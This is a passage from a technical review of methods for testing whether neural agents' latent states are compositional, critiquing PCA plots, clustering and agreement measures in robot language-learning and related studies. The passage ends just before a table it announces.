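This matters for compositional claims because the hard feature is an interaction. Each input's effect on it depends on the other inputs, just as the color's effect on the second number of the swapped code depends on the verb. If agents have the same bias, interactions will tend to fall on minor components, and the agents' codes will look more additive in plots than they are.

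In the 2024 experiments, the gap had two main causes: features that a network learns first tend to take up more variance, and networks learn easy features first. A linear classifier could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check for "at least one but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two methods produce different patterns of activity, and a mixture of methods spreads the variance over many directions. The researchers therefore also measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the relevant inputs. When they used this measure and trained the hard feature first, the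 gap vanished and in some cases slightly reversed.

Other properties of the training also affected how much variance a feature took up. Features present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that reported several features in sequence, those reported earlier tended to take up more variance near the output, as did features with more possible values. An agent's verbs and colors can differ in all of these respects, so the relative size of their effects on a plot is weak evidence of their importance to the agent.

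The bias does not always favor the easy feature. Under some optimizers, networks trained to convergence with dropout (random silencing of units during training) slightly favored the hard one. Conventional convolutional image classifiers gave most variance to color, the easiest feature. ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, favored shape, but they favored color and texture when the labels had only two values and the images contained two irrelevant objects. So one cannot correct an agent's plot by assuming a standard bias.

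The 2025 paper adds an extreme case in which a plot would show nothing useful. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, and the result of each step, once decrypted, matches what that step would have produced from the original data. A system could therefore process a verb and a color systematically while its states looked like noise. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as composition in van Gelder's functional sense. Since a sufficiently complicated decoder could also recover the words from a conjunctive code, they question whether analyzing representations can ever rigorously confirm that a system computes compositionally.

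The example proves that such a system is possible, but it doesn't show that training produces one. According to the paper, homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learned systems have simpler codes. Still, because such a system is possible, an agent could have a compositional code even if a plot shows no verb or color pattern.

The high-variance features that PCA found in Lampinen and colleagues' networks did influence the output, so the analysis was correct, though incomplete. Ignoring variance would not help, because many directions contain only noise. In their two-output network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer are irrelevant to behavior. Interventions solve only part of the problem, since researchers often use PCA or a similar method to choose what to alter. Lampinen and colleagues mainly recommend characterizing behavior completely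 and then accounting for all of it. By this standard, if an agent that follows commands reliably picks the right color but the plot shows no trace of color, the plot is missing something that the agent uses.

### Components chosen for their labels

A plot in *Language Model-Based Paired Variational Autoencoders for Robotic Language Learning* (Özdemir, Kerzel and colleagues, 2022) shows how much depends on the choice of components. A simulated humanoid robot pushed, pulled or slid one of two cubes, slowly or fast. Three verbs, six colors and two speeds gave 36 descriptions, such as "push red slowly". One network compressed each description into a short vector, another did the same for each movement, and training pulled the vectors of matching pairs together. PCA was then run on the vectors of the 36 descriptions and 144 movements together. Speed separated along component 1, color along component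 3 and the verb along component 6. The researchers concluded that the model learns the compositionality of language.

The plot skips components 2, 4 and 5 because, according to a footnote, components 2 to 6 had very similar variances, and 3 and 6 separated color and verb best. The researchers therefore used the labels to choose among 20 possible ways of assigning two of these five components to color and verb. When variances are nearly equal, small changes in the data can rotate the components into one another, so another training run might not give the same axes. The plot shows that the vectors contain directions that distinguish the words, but a one-hot code contains such directions too, and the researchers did not measure whether the shifts between words were parallel.

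Speed may also be prominent simply because it has the fewest values. Suppose each word had its own input unit and there were no network. The two speeds would then differ along one direction with variance 1/2, the three verbs would spread over two directions with variance 1/3 each, and the six colors would spread over five directions with variance 1/6 each, so speed would come first. The actual model used BERT, a language model pretrained on text, to read the descriptions, so its input did not have this form, but the calculation shows why the plot needs a comparison with the raw input.

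The movement vectors had the same arrangement as the description vectors, which Özdemir and colleagues attribute to the training that pulled matching pairs together. They also looked for the position of the cube, found it on none of the leading components and concluded that the model does not learn it there. Their explanation is plausible, because the part of the model that generates the movement also receives camera images and can find the cube in them. However, the hard feature in the experiments above was also missing from the leading components of networks that used it, so the evidence shows only that position accounts for little of the variance.

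### An additive code that looked random

In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to navigate to an object from an instruction such as "red sphere". They held out five of the 25 combinations of five colors and five shapes. They compared four text encoders and trained three agents with each. BERT and CLIP (which was pretrained on captioned images) stayed fixed except for an added linear layer. The "vanilla" encoder learned from scratch, and the one-hot encoder had one input unit per word. The table gives the average number of training episodes the agents needed to reach the target reward.

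| Text encoder | Training combinations | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56,200 | 72,600 |
| One-hot | 67,400 | 94,800 |
| Vanilla | 116,200 | 185,900 |
| BERT | 109,000 | not reached by 200,000 |

After 50,000 episodes, the first two components of the CLIP encoder's output corresponded to color and shape, while the points for BERT still overlapped heavily. Lin and colleagues call these plots "word embeddings", but each point represents a whole two-word instruction, so the plots do show combinations. However, they show them in the text encoder rather than in the recurrent network that controls movement. As the previous section explained, structure so close to the text may only reflect the input.

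The trained linear layer also makes the CLIP plot harder to interpret. CLIP represents each instruction with 512 numbers. With so many numbers and only 25 instructions, a linear layer can generally move the points into almost any arrangement, so the orderly positions of the 20 training instructions are weak evidence. The five held-out instructions, which the plot marks separately, are more informative because the layer was not trained on them, and they fitted the same pattern.

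The one-hot encoder is a single linear layer applied to an input with one unit per word, so its output is always the sum of a color vector, a shape vector and perhaps a constant. The code is therefore exactly additive at every stage of training, even though Lin and colleagues describe the output as randomly distributed before training and clearly separated by color and shape afterward.

The plot looked random because the input varies equally in eight directions, four for color and four for shape. A random layer makes the variation only somewhat unequal across these directions, so the first two components are an arbitrary mixture that omits most of the code. The five shapes still form the same figure for every color, but the copies overlap so much that the points look scattered. Training changed the sizes and directions of the word vectors, but it could not have made the code more additive.

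By contrast, only the vanilla encoder's output formed clusters before training. The researchers attribute this to the way CLIP's tokenizer splits up the text, but the encoder's design offers another possible explanation. It averages the 512 numbers for each token into one before applying a linear layer. If each word is a single token, all colors lie along one direction and all shapes along another, so two components capture all the variation. This code is as additive as the one-hot encoder's and looked tidier at the start, yet the agents needed almost twice as many episodes to master the held-out combinations.

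Lin and colleagues also applied PCA to the recurrent network, using its average activity for 50 three-word instructions such as "red sphere cylinder". Three components accounted for 90% of the variance in agents trained only on two-word instructions, compared with seven in agents that had first learned single colors and shapes. The agents that had learned single words first also did much better on unseen three-word combinations, with an average reward of 5.5 against −5.1. The researchers suggest that the larger space allows the agent to represent more complex combinations.

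These counts rule out a one-hot code, which would need 45 components to reach 90%. Both three and seven are consistent with an additive code, which has at most eight directions for these instructions, four for color and four for shape. But many non-additive codes also fit into so few dimensions, so the counts do not show that either code is additive.

### Separation that is not an artifact

Groups that are apart on a PCA plot are also apart in the full space, because projecting two points onto PCA axes can only bring them closer together or leave their distance unchanged. Projection can still create false squares and hide real differences. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about separation in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*. In their system, one language model plans a household task in a text-based simulation and passes its internal states, instead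 of words, to a second model that acts. The researchers averaged the states over each of 3,119 plans and labelled each average by type of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The types occupied distinguishable regions on the first two components. They argue that this separation is not a projection artifact because PCA preserves the global structure of the variance.

The states do separate by task type, but this does not show whether they are compositional. Plans for heating and cooling contain different words, so a simple word count might separate them as well. The task types also do not form a grid, though some could be combined with objects to make one, since heating, cooling and cleaning can each apply to several objects. A test of compositionality would then need to label the points by object too, and check whether the step from heating to cooling is the same for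 each object.

The same study gives another reason not to judge a component's importance by how far it moves the states on a plot. The states pass through a small trained network, called an adapter, before the second model uses them. The adapter shifted the average state of each task type by only 1% to 21% of the typical spread within that type. Yet when Du and colleagues trained the system without it, success on familiar kinds of task fell from 70.5% to 4.1%.

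Swapping the messages gives better evidence that the second model uses their content. When the model received a message from a different task, its success rate was 61.4%, about the same as with no message (62.1%). This shows that the message as a whole matters, but it doesn't show whether the message has separate parts for the action and the object.

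## A robot arm that learned verbs and colors

The robot arm described in the first section links each sentence to its movement through a latent state of ten numbers, which is small enough to inspect directly. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues plotted these vectors and argued from the plot that the model composes verbs with nouns. An earlier robot had already linked sentences to movements through such a vector, known as a parametric bias (PB). The experiments on that robot included controls that the later study lacks, and they help to interpret the later study's plot.

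### How one vector links a sentence to a movement

In *Learning Semantic Combinatoriality from the Interaction between Linguistic and Behavioral Processes*, Sugita and Tani (2005) trained a small wheeled robot to point at, push or hit one of three objects. Each command paired one of three verbs with one of six nouns. The red object was always on the left, the blue one in the middle and the green one on the right, so "red" and "left" were synonyms, and the 18 possible commands described only nine behaviors.

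The model has two recurrent networks. One predicts the next word of a sentence, and the other predicts the next motor command and a few sensor readings. Each network has six additional inputs, the PB vector, which stay constant throughout a sequence. All sequences share the same connection weights, but each has its own PB vector. In the language network, only this vector determines whether the output is "push red" or "hit blue". Every entry in a sequence's vector starts at 0.5, and training adjusts it, together with the weights, to reduce the prediction error for that sequence.

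Another rule links the two networks. At each training step, the vector for a sentence and the vector for the matching movement each move a fraction of the way toward the other. If the fraction is 0.1 and an entry is 0.2 for the sentence and 0.8 for the movement, the values become 0.26 and 0.74. By the end of training, the two vectors are nearly the same.

To carry out a command, the model keeps its weights fixed and searches for the PB vector with which the language network reproduces the sentence most accurately. The movement network then runs with that vector. The same search works for a held-out command, which has no vector from training.

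Suppose the PB vectors form the additive code from the first section, and the language network has learned that a high first number produces "lift" and a high second number produces "blue". When the search for "lift blue" starts at the midpoint, (2, 0.5), raising the first number reduces the error on the verb, and raising the second reduces the error on the color. The search ends near (4, 1), although no training example had that vector. The robot will lift the blue block only if the movement network also treats the two numbers separately. With a conjunctive code, the search may end at a vector from which the movement network can't produce a meaningful movement.

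### What the language network learns without any movements

Sugita and Tani trained the model on 14 of the 18 sentences, leaving out "point green", "point right", "push red" and "push left". They left out both sentences in each synonymous pair so that the robot could not learn a missing command from its synonym. The robot carried out all four missing commands correctly. The PB vectors formed a similar arrangement in three repetitions with other held-out sentences, but performance declined gradually when they removed more than four.

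This test was easier than it may appear, because the movement network had practiced all nine behaviors, including pointing at the green object and pushing the red one. It had never received the sentences for those two, so the robot only had to connect each new sentence to a familiar movement.

The researchers also trained each network alone. The language network's PB vectors formed the pattern an additive code predicts. The six nouns made the same figure for each verb, and the vectors for held-out sentences were in the right places. This network had never received information about movements, so the regularity must have come from the sentences. But the search could not find a good vector for every pair of words, and ungrammatical pairs, such as two nouns, tended to produce larger errors.

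The movement network, trained alone, formed nine clusters with no clear grid. When the researchers trained the two networks together, the movement vectors became more regular, and synonyms such as "point red" and "point left" ended up close together in the language network. The input units for "red" and "left" have nothing in common, so the similarity must have come from the movements. The synonyms are therefore better evidence of the robot's experience shaping its language vectors than the grid is.

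In Sugita and Tani's view, "red" has a meaning only in connection with pointing, pushing and hitting, and the vectors only place sentences relative to one another. They do not conclude that the robot builds the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. They had already called this view "holistic" in the title of an earlier report, *A Holistic Approach to Compositional Semantics* (Sugita and Tani, 2003). The view is compatible with an additive code, which also fixes only the differences between word vectors. In van Gelder's terms, their argument counts against concatenative composition but not against functional composition.

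### From the wheeled robot to the arm

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues made the task harder in two ways. They placed the blocks at random positions, so the model could not treat "red" as another word for "left". They also removed the movements for held-out combinations from training, along with the sentences. They recorded ten sequences of about 50 time steps for each of the 40 combinations on a physical arm.

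The new model still has a language network that produces a sentence from a PB vector. Separate networks predict the camera image and the angles of the arm's joints, and an associative network connects the two. At every time step, the associative network also produces its own estimate of the PB vector. Training minimizes the sum

L = L_image + L_joints + L_words + k Σₜ (estimateₜ − PB)² + w × complexity

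The first three terms are prediction errors. The fourth, with k = 100, penalizes any difference between the associative network's estimates and the sentence's PB vector. Since that vector is constant, the estimates have to stay constant while the arm moves. The last term, with w = 0.05, penalizes large differences between the associative network's random variables and the values the network would predict from its past activity. The researchers base this sum on the free-energy principle, a theory that the brain minimizes the mismatch between its predictions and sensations.

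Given the words of a held-out command, the model again searches with fixed weights, this time adjusting the PB vector and the variables of the associative network together. The search aims to make the language network produce the right words and the associative network's estimates match the vector. In each of 50 rounds, the model generates five sequences. The sequence with the smallest error becomes the plan, which contains a predicted video and a trajectory for the joints. The PB vector therefore affects the movement only indirectly, by constraining the associative network, whereas in the wheeled robot it was a direct input to the movement network.

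### Errors on new positions and new combinations

The researchers trained the model on grids of four sizes, with three training ratios per size and five random seeds per condition. They compared the model's plans with recordings of the correct movement. The table gives the average error for trained commands with blocks in new positions and for held-out combinations. The third column gives the number of trained combinations minus the number of free vectors in an additive code. For example, the code has 12 free vectors for five colors and eight verbs, so with 32 trained combinations the difference is 20.

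| Colors × verbs | Trained combinations | Surplus | Error, new positions | Error, held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 8 | 32 of 40 | 20 | 0.0306 | 0.0361 |
| 5 × 8 | 24 of 40 | 12 | 0.0331 | 0.0500 |
| 5 × 8 | 16 of 40 | 4 | 0.0342 | 0.0710 |
| 5 × 6 | 24 of 30 | 14 | 0.0328 | 0.0494 |
| 5 × 6 | 18 of 30 | 8 | 0.0334 | 0.0597 |
| 5 × 6 | 12 of 30 | 2 | 0.0346 | 0.0890 |
| 5 × 3 | 12 of 15 | 5 | 0.0346 | 0.0615 |
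| 5 × 3 | 9 of 15 | 2 | 0.0351 | 0.0791 |
| 5 × 3 | 6 of 15 | −1 | 0.0395 | 0.1071 |
| 3 × 3 | 7 of 9 | 2 | 0.0341 | 0.0655 |
| 3 × 3 | 6 of 9 | 1 | 0.0344 | 0.0896 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 of 9 | −2 | 0.0405 | 0.1226 |

New positions caused little difficulty in any condition. The error on held-out combinations depended strongly on both the vocabulary and the training ratio, ranging from 18% higher than on new positions in the best condition to three times as high in the worst. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe the results at the lowest ratio (40%, or 33% in the smallest grid) as poor whatever the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary still helped at that ratio.

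The surplus accounts for most of this pattern. Across the 12 conditions, a larger surplus goes with a smaller error, except that the 3 × 3 grid with seven trained combinations did better than the 5 × 8 grid with 16. The training ratio alone predicts the order of the errors less well. The link between surplus and error does not prove that the model has an additive code, since other ways of sharing information between commands would also benefit from more overlap.

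A negative surplus means that even a perfectly additive learner could not work out every held-out command. With three trained combinations in a 3 × 3 grid, either each verb occurs with only one color, so no learner can separate the verb's effect from the color's, or some word is missing from training. Failure in these two conditions is therefore not evidence that the model cannot compose.

The researchers hope that, for larger vocabularies, the necessary experience will grow with the sum of the numbers of verbs, nouns and modifiers rather than with their product. The number of free vectors in an additive code does grow this way. Whether the model could learn hundreds of words from so few combinations is an open question, which they propose testing.

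The researchers also report that groups with more varied combinations always did better. The order of the average errors supports this, but the difference between the 5 × 3 and 3 × 3 grids at the highest ratio narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). In the reverse task, where the model watched a movement and had to produce the sentence, the 5 × 3 grid did slightly better than the 5 × 6 grid at that ratio (62.0% success against 61.7%). The supplement shows only one division into trained and held-out combinations per condition, so the five seeds show how much results vary between trained models, but not how much they depend on which combinations were held out.

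In most failures, the model produced a coherent sequence for a different command, with the wrong color or the wrong action. The researchers infer that the problem lay in the abstract representation of the command, not in the control of the arm. This is plausible and fits the small errors on new positions.

Their second experiment provides less evidence about composition. They removed the model's visual attention and its visual working memory, which stores parts of the image. Without these components, the share of tests in which the predicted video was accurate fell from 81.25% to 51.5% for new positions and from 76.25% to 46% for held-out combinations. The gap between the two kinds of test barely changed, from 5 to 5.5 points, so the components seem to help the model predict images in general rather than combine words.

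The journal version appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2025. A press release from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, includes a chart from the journal version that compares the same four vocabularies. The errors again rise as the vocabulary shrinks. The chart's scale ends at 0.07, which is consistent with the preprint's range of 0.0361 to 0.0655 at the highest ratio. According to the caption, the largest group was trained on 40 combinations, but in the preprint the whole grid has 40 combinations, and at most 32 were used for training.

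### From the plot to the claim

To see how the PB vectors were arranged, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues used kernel PCA with a linear kernel, which is identical to ordinary PCA. They plotted the average position of each command on the first two components and colored the points by block color.

In the 5 × 8 grid, the three stacking phrases were on the left, the four "move" phrases on the right and "grasp" in between. The order within each group was also largely the same for all five colors. The 5 × 6 grid was similarly consistent, but in the two grids with three verbs the arrangement varied from color to color. The researchers take the shared arrangement to imply compositionality between verbs and nouns. They also argue that the model extends this compositionality to held-out commands, and does so better with a larger vocabulary.

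A figure that repeats for every color is the right pattern to look for, but the variance explained does not strengthen the case, because the two components accounted for over 90% of the variance in all four grids, including those where the model generalized badly. The high percentage does show that training placed the command vectors close to a plane. If all verbs were equally far apart, and so were all colors, two components of a 5 × 8 grid would capture only about 24%. But the remaining variance, up to 10%, could still include substantial interactions, since the whole departure from addition in the swapped code takes up only 6%.

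The researchers also judged the similarity of the arrangements by eye, which makes it hard to compare the grids, because three verbs form a triangle, while with eight verbs the wide gap between stacking and moving can dominate what a viewer sees. A numerical score such as the additive R², with a suitable baseline for each grid, would allow a fairer comparison. The averages in the main plot hide how widely the vectors for one command spread, though the supplement plots the individual vectors.

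Both plots cover only the highest training ratio. In these four conditions, the grids with larger vocabularies also had more trained combinations, more regular arrangements and smaller errors (though the two smallest grids had nearly equal errors), so the effects are hard to separate. The most useful additional plot would show the 5 × 8 grid with 16 trained combinations, where the error was almost twice as high as with 32. If the arrangement were equally regular in both cases, regularity would not be enough for success. If it broke down along with performance, the proposed link between regularity and performance would be more convincing, because the vocabulary would be the same.

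The plot is also weak evidence for another of the paper's conclusions, that learning to move shaped the language vectors. The researchers point out that commands for similar actions have similar vectors. But the stacking commands also share the words "put" and "on", and the moving commands share "move", so the sentences alone could have produced these groups. The "move" phrases appear in the order right, back, front, left, which puts opposite directions at the two ends, as one might expect if the movements mattered. But a random order would put opposite directions at the ends a third of the time.

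Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report neither of two controls that Sugita and Tani used. One was a set of synonyms, which separated similarity of movement from similarity of wording. The other was a language-only network, which showed how much structure the sentences could produce by themselves. The correct position of a held-out command on the plot is ambiguous because Sugita and Tani's language-only network also put held-out sentences in the right places. The model's success in planning movements for such commands is stronger evidence, since it requires the networks for vision and movement to use the combination too.

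### "Green" as a block and as a destination

In the stacking commands, a color word can name either the block to pick up or the block underneath. Since the grid counts "put on green" as a verb, the shared arrangement suggests only that this phrase relates to "grasp" in much the same way whether the moved block is red or blue. It does not show whether "green" in "put red on green" has anything in common with "green" in "grasp green". The model could succeed on the whole grid even if the two were unrelated words with the same spelling.

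ZME Science, a popular science site, claims more than the experiment showed. In its example, a robot that has learned "move red left" and "put blue on red" can then work out "put red on blue". But the study used only green, blue and yellow blocks as the base of a stack, so "put blue on red" was not among the commands. Even without that error, the study would not support the example, because it never tested whether the model could transfer a word between the roles of moved block and base.

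The vocabulary would allow such a test, because the model learns "red" only as the color of the block it moves. A command such as "put green on red" would use a familiar word in an unfamiliar position, and success would be evidence of what Hadley calls strong systematicity. Researchers could also examine the representation by comparing the change from "grasp green" to "grasp blue" with the change from "put red on green" to "put red on blue". A consistent relation between the two changes across several colors would suggest that the roles share a representation of color. The changes need not be equal, because the model also has to distinguish the roles.

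### Plans that no robot carried out

The researchers recorded the training data on a physical arm but tested only the plans that the model generated. A plan counted as successful if its average visual error was at most 0.05 and its average joint error was at most 0.01, close to the errors at the end of training. They estimated that about 75% of plans for held-out combinations succeeded when the model was trained on 60% of the combinations in the 5 × 8 grid. This supports the behavioral claim for weak systematicity if "behavior" means a predicted movement.

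The researchers acknowledge that a real arm might do worse. The model predicts images of only 64 × 64 pixels, and a one-pixel error can shift the estimated position of a block by several centimeters, which matters when the blocks are 5 cm wide. Generating a single plan also takes several minutes. The researchers are also cautious about language learning in children, calling their result a minimal potential solution to the puzzle of how children learn so much from limited examples. OIST is more confident, saying the model "still achieves compositionality" despite its small dataset. *Curiosity-Driven Co-Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, studies simulated robots that learn language and action together as they explore.

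## Grouping the states into clusters

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues judged by eye that the robot arm's stacking commands were separate from its moving commands. A clustering algorithm instead groups the full latent states by the distances between them. It does not use the words of the commands, so the experimenter can check afterwards whether the groups correspond to verbs or colors. Standard algorithms put each state in only one group, which is a problem for testing compositional claims because "push red" belongs both with the other "push" commands and with the other red ones.

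### Two ways to form groups

The k-means algorithm divides the states into k groups, a number that the experimenter chooses in advance:

1. Pick k states as the starting centers.
2. Assign each state to the nearest center.
3. Move each center to the average of its states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state changes group.

The aim is to minimize the sum of squared distances between states and their centers, but the algorithm can stop before reaching the minimum. In the additive code, "push red" is at (0, 0), "push blue" at (0, 1), "lift red" at (4, 0) and "lift blue" at (4, 1). If the algorithm starts from the two red commands, each blue command joins the red one with the same verb. The centers move to (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5), and the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1. If it starts from the two "push" commands, each "lift" command joins the "push" command of the same color. The centers move to (2, 0)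 and (2, 1), no states change group, and the algorithm stops with a sum of 16. Researchers therefore run it from many starting points and keep the result with the smallest sum, which here is the division by verb.

Hierarchical clustering produces a tree. In its usual form, each state begins as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. The height of each join in the tree is the distance between the two groups merged there. Single linkage defines this distance by the closest pair of states, complete linkage by the farthest pair, and average linkage by the mean over all pairs. In the additive code, the two "push" commands merge at a distance of 1, as do the two "lift" commands. The "push" and "lift" groups then merge at 4 with single linkage, 4.12 with complete linkage and 4.06 with average linkage.

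The heights at which clusters merge matter as much as the branches. In the one-hot code, every merger happens at a height of √2, so the order is arbitrary. The software still draws a tree, but its shape depends on tiny differences between recordings.

How many clusters to accept is a separate choice, because more clusters always fit at least as well. For the additive code, the smallest possible sum is 17 with one cluster, 1 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four. A common rule is to stop where the improvement levels off, in this case at two. Another is to choose the number with the highest average silhouette. The silhouette of a state is

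s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A value near 1 means that the state fits well in its group, and a negative value means that it is closer to another one. With two clusters, a is 1 and b is 4.06 for every state, which gives 0.75. With three, the average drops to 0.38, because a state alone in its group scores 0 by convention.

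The result also depends on the recordings. If there are ten recordings of each command and they are nearly identical, the silhouette score will be highest with four clusters, one per command. The same would be true of the swapped and one-hot codes, so finding a cluster for every command is not evidence of composition.

### Measuring agreement with the words

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two groupings of the same states, such as the clusters and the verbs, by counting pairs. Let T be the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, A the number together in the first, B the number together in the second and N the number of all pairs. By chance, one would expect AB/N pairs to be together in both. The index is

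ARI = (T − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N)

The ARI is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. When the clusters of the additive code match the verbs, T, A and B are all 2 and N is 6, so the ARI is 1. When the same clusters are compared with the colors, T is 0 and the ARI is −0.5. This score is low because the clusters match the verbs perfectly, so it does not show that the states lack information about color.

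Finer clusters do not solve the problem. With ten recordings of each command and one cluster per command, the ARI is 0.48 for both the verbs and the colors, but it is also 0.48 for the meaningless diagonal grouping that puts "push red" with "lift blue".

A third measure groups the states by the words themselves. The variance within groups is the sum of the squared distances from each state to its group's average. The variance between groups is the sum of the squared distances from each group's average to the overall average, counted once for every state in the group. The between-group share is the variance between groups divided by the sum of the two variances. In the additive code, this share is 16/17 (0.94) for the verbs and 1/17 (0.06) for the colors.

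### Whether the clusters survive a change of data

The ARI can also compare two clusterings of overlapping data. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) used it in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* to test how stable clusters are. They repeatedly drew 70% of the observations from each of a range of datasets, such as measurements of beans or tumors, and compared the clusters on the observations that two samples shared. The clusters were more stable than rankings of the features that matter most for a prediction.

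On average, the most stable methods were a version of k-means that spreads out its starting centers and spectral clustering, which groups points through their similarities to one another. Hierarchical clustering with single linkage was the least stable. Different methods often disagreed on the same data, with most ARI values around 0.5. Values were similar when the researchers used different methods to reduce the data to a few dimensions before clustering.

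Gan and colleagues did not study network states, so their figures may not apply to agents, but their procedure does. With 40 commands, an experimenter can leave out 12 at random, cluster the rest and repeat. Stable clusters are not necessarily meaningful, however. For one breast cancer dataset, the clusters in the reduced data were moderately stable but did not match the known classes at all. Similarly, the split by verb is equally stable in the additive code and the swapped code, which is not additive, so its stability does not show that a code is additive.

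### Two codes with the same clusters

In the swapped code, "lift red" and "lift blue" have changed places. Since both commands are in the "lift" cluster, the swap affects neither the k-means result nor the tree. Even the labels on the branches match, because a tree can show the two members of a pair in either order.

| Measure | Additive, verb | Additive, color | Swapped, verb | Swapped, color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
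| ARI with two clusters | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average silhouette, words as groups | 0.75 | −0.36 | 0.75 | −0.39 |
| Between-group share | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0 |

No single division of the states can match both the verbs and the colors. A tree has more levels, but it has to separate red from blue once under "push" and again under "lift". It does not record which group under "push" corresponds to which group under "lift", and an additive code requires that correspondence.

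The between-group share avoids the problem because the experimenter can calculate it once for each factor. On a complete grid with one state per command, the two shares add up to the additive R², which is 100% for the additive code and 94% for the swapped one.

### Clustering again without the verb averages

Clustering can reveal a second factor if the experimenter first removes the dominant one. In both codes, the average is (0, 0.5) for "push" and (4, 0.5) for "lift". Subtracting each verb's average from its states leaves the following:

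| Command | Additive code | Swapped code |
|---|---|---|
| push red | (0, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| push blue | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| lift red | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| lift blue | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |

In the additive code, the two red commands now coincide, as do the two blue ones, so the clusters match the colors perfectly. In the swapped code, each cluster contains one red and one blue command. The one-hot code gives a tie, because "push red" ends up equally far from "lift red" and "lift blue".

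The step requires a complete grid. If "lift blue" is missing, the "lift" average is the state for "lift red", and subtracting it leaves (0, 0), halfway between red and blue. Clusters that match the colors do not prove that a code is additive, even on a complete grid. If changing red to blue added 3 to the second number under "lift" but only 1 under "push", the colors would still separate cleanly, although the interaction would be (0, 2).

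Without this step, clusters mainly show which factor dominates and which commands have similar states. Researchers can separately test whether the agent needs the differences within a cluster by replacing each state with its cluster's center and running the agent on new inputs.

*Generalization in Multimodal Language Learning from Simulation* (Eisermann, Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier network that learned language from a robot's experience. The network's states clustered by action and, less clearly, by object and color. An additive code would produce this pattern if actions accounted for the most variance, but so would many non-additive codes.

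Eisermann and colleagues trained a network to describe what a simulated robot arm was doing. Its accuracy on held-out combinations ranged from 0% to 67%, depending on the variety of objects, colors and actions in training. They infer that any compositional code in the network would emerge gradually, but they did not examine its states. If the code does emerge gradually, a graded measure such as the between-group share suits it better than a division into clusters.

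### Elman's tree of words

The best-known tree of network states comes from Elman (1990), who trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words. Each of the 29 words had its own input unit, so the input contained no information about word classes. After training, he recorded the 150 hidden units at each of the 27,354 words in the text, averaged the states for each word over all its contexts, and built the tree by applying hierarchical clustering to the 29 averages.

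The tree separated verbs from nouns. It divided the verbs by whether they required an object, allowed one or took none, and it divided the nouns into animate and inanimate. Further down, it separated humans from animals, large animals from small ones, and breakable objects from food. A tree suits these categories because they are nested, so every large animal is also an animate noun. Color and action in commands are not nested this way, since a red command need not be a "push" command.

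Elman reported Tony Plate's warning that averaging the states might create an artifact. The state at each word depends strongly on the words before it, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words. The averaged states for words of the same class would therefore be similar even if the network had learned nothing about classes. A tree from an untrained network would show how much of the structure arises this way.

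Averaging over contexts also removes the combinations that a test of compositionality needs. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) trained the same kind of network on strings from an artificial grammar. Its cluster analyses showed that the states carried information about the whole preceding sequence, to the extent that it was relevant to prediction.

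### Clusters of units

The analyses so far group commands by the activity they produce in the network. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (Yang, Ganichev and colleagues, 2018) instead groups units by their activity across commands. Its dataset, COG, contains 44 tasks in which a network follows a written instruction about a series of images, such as reporting the color of an object it saw earlier. The researchers left out each task in turn and trained ten networks on the other 43. The best of the ten networks for each task averaged 85.4% on the left-out task, compared with 26.7% for guessing and 95.7% on trained tasks.

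To see how the network did this, Yang and colleagues examined its controller, the recurrent part that directs attention and memory. For each unit and task, they calculated the task variance, which is how much the unit's activity varies across examples of that task. Units with similar patterns of variance across the tasks formed clusters. This fits an earlier suggestion that a network can perform many tasks by combining groups of units, each of which supports one operation.

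Such clusters don't show whether a code is compositional. Suppose each verb in the small grid is a task. In the additive code, the first unit has a task variance of 0 under both verbs, and the second has 0.25 under both. The swapped code gives the same four numbers. If the two units instead carry the sum and the difference of the original numbers, both have a task variance of 0.25 under both verbs, so they look like one cluster even though the code is still additive. Task variance also doesn't detect units that only signal the current task. Yang and colleagues excluded units with a total task variance below 0.01, which would remove the verb unit.

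They looked for compositional structure separately, by averaging the controller's activity for each task and applying PCA. In an example plot of six of the 44 tasks, the second component was a shared direction from shape tasks to the corresponding color tasks. An additive code predicts this kind of parallel shift, but the researchers call the analysis preliminary, and they did not report testing whether moving a state along this direction makes the network switch tasks. The controller also receives information from the instruction, so the shift may partly reflect the different words in the instructions.

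### Walls and goals in a maze

Between-group shares are available for the agents in *A framework for the emergence and analysis of language in social learning agents* (Wieczorek, Tchumatchenko and colleagues, 2024). Each "teacher" network learned to reach one goal in one maze of 4 × 4 squares, with at most one square blocked by a wall. Its knowledge took the form of a Q-matrix, which gives the expected future reward for each move from each square. An autoencoder network compressed this matrix into a message of five numbers, which a "student" network used to find the goal.

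In one version, training required only that the message be small and allow the autoencoder to reconstruct the Q-matrix. In the other, called "with feedback", training also rewarded messages that helped the student succeed. The researchers then had the trained student produce its own matrices and encoded these as messages. The table combines their results with figures from the preprint, *A framework for the emergence and analysis of language in social learning agents* (2023). The last column is the sum of the two shares.

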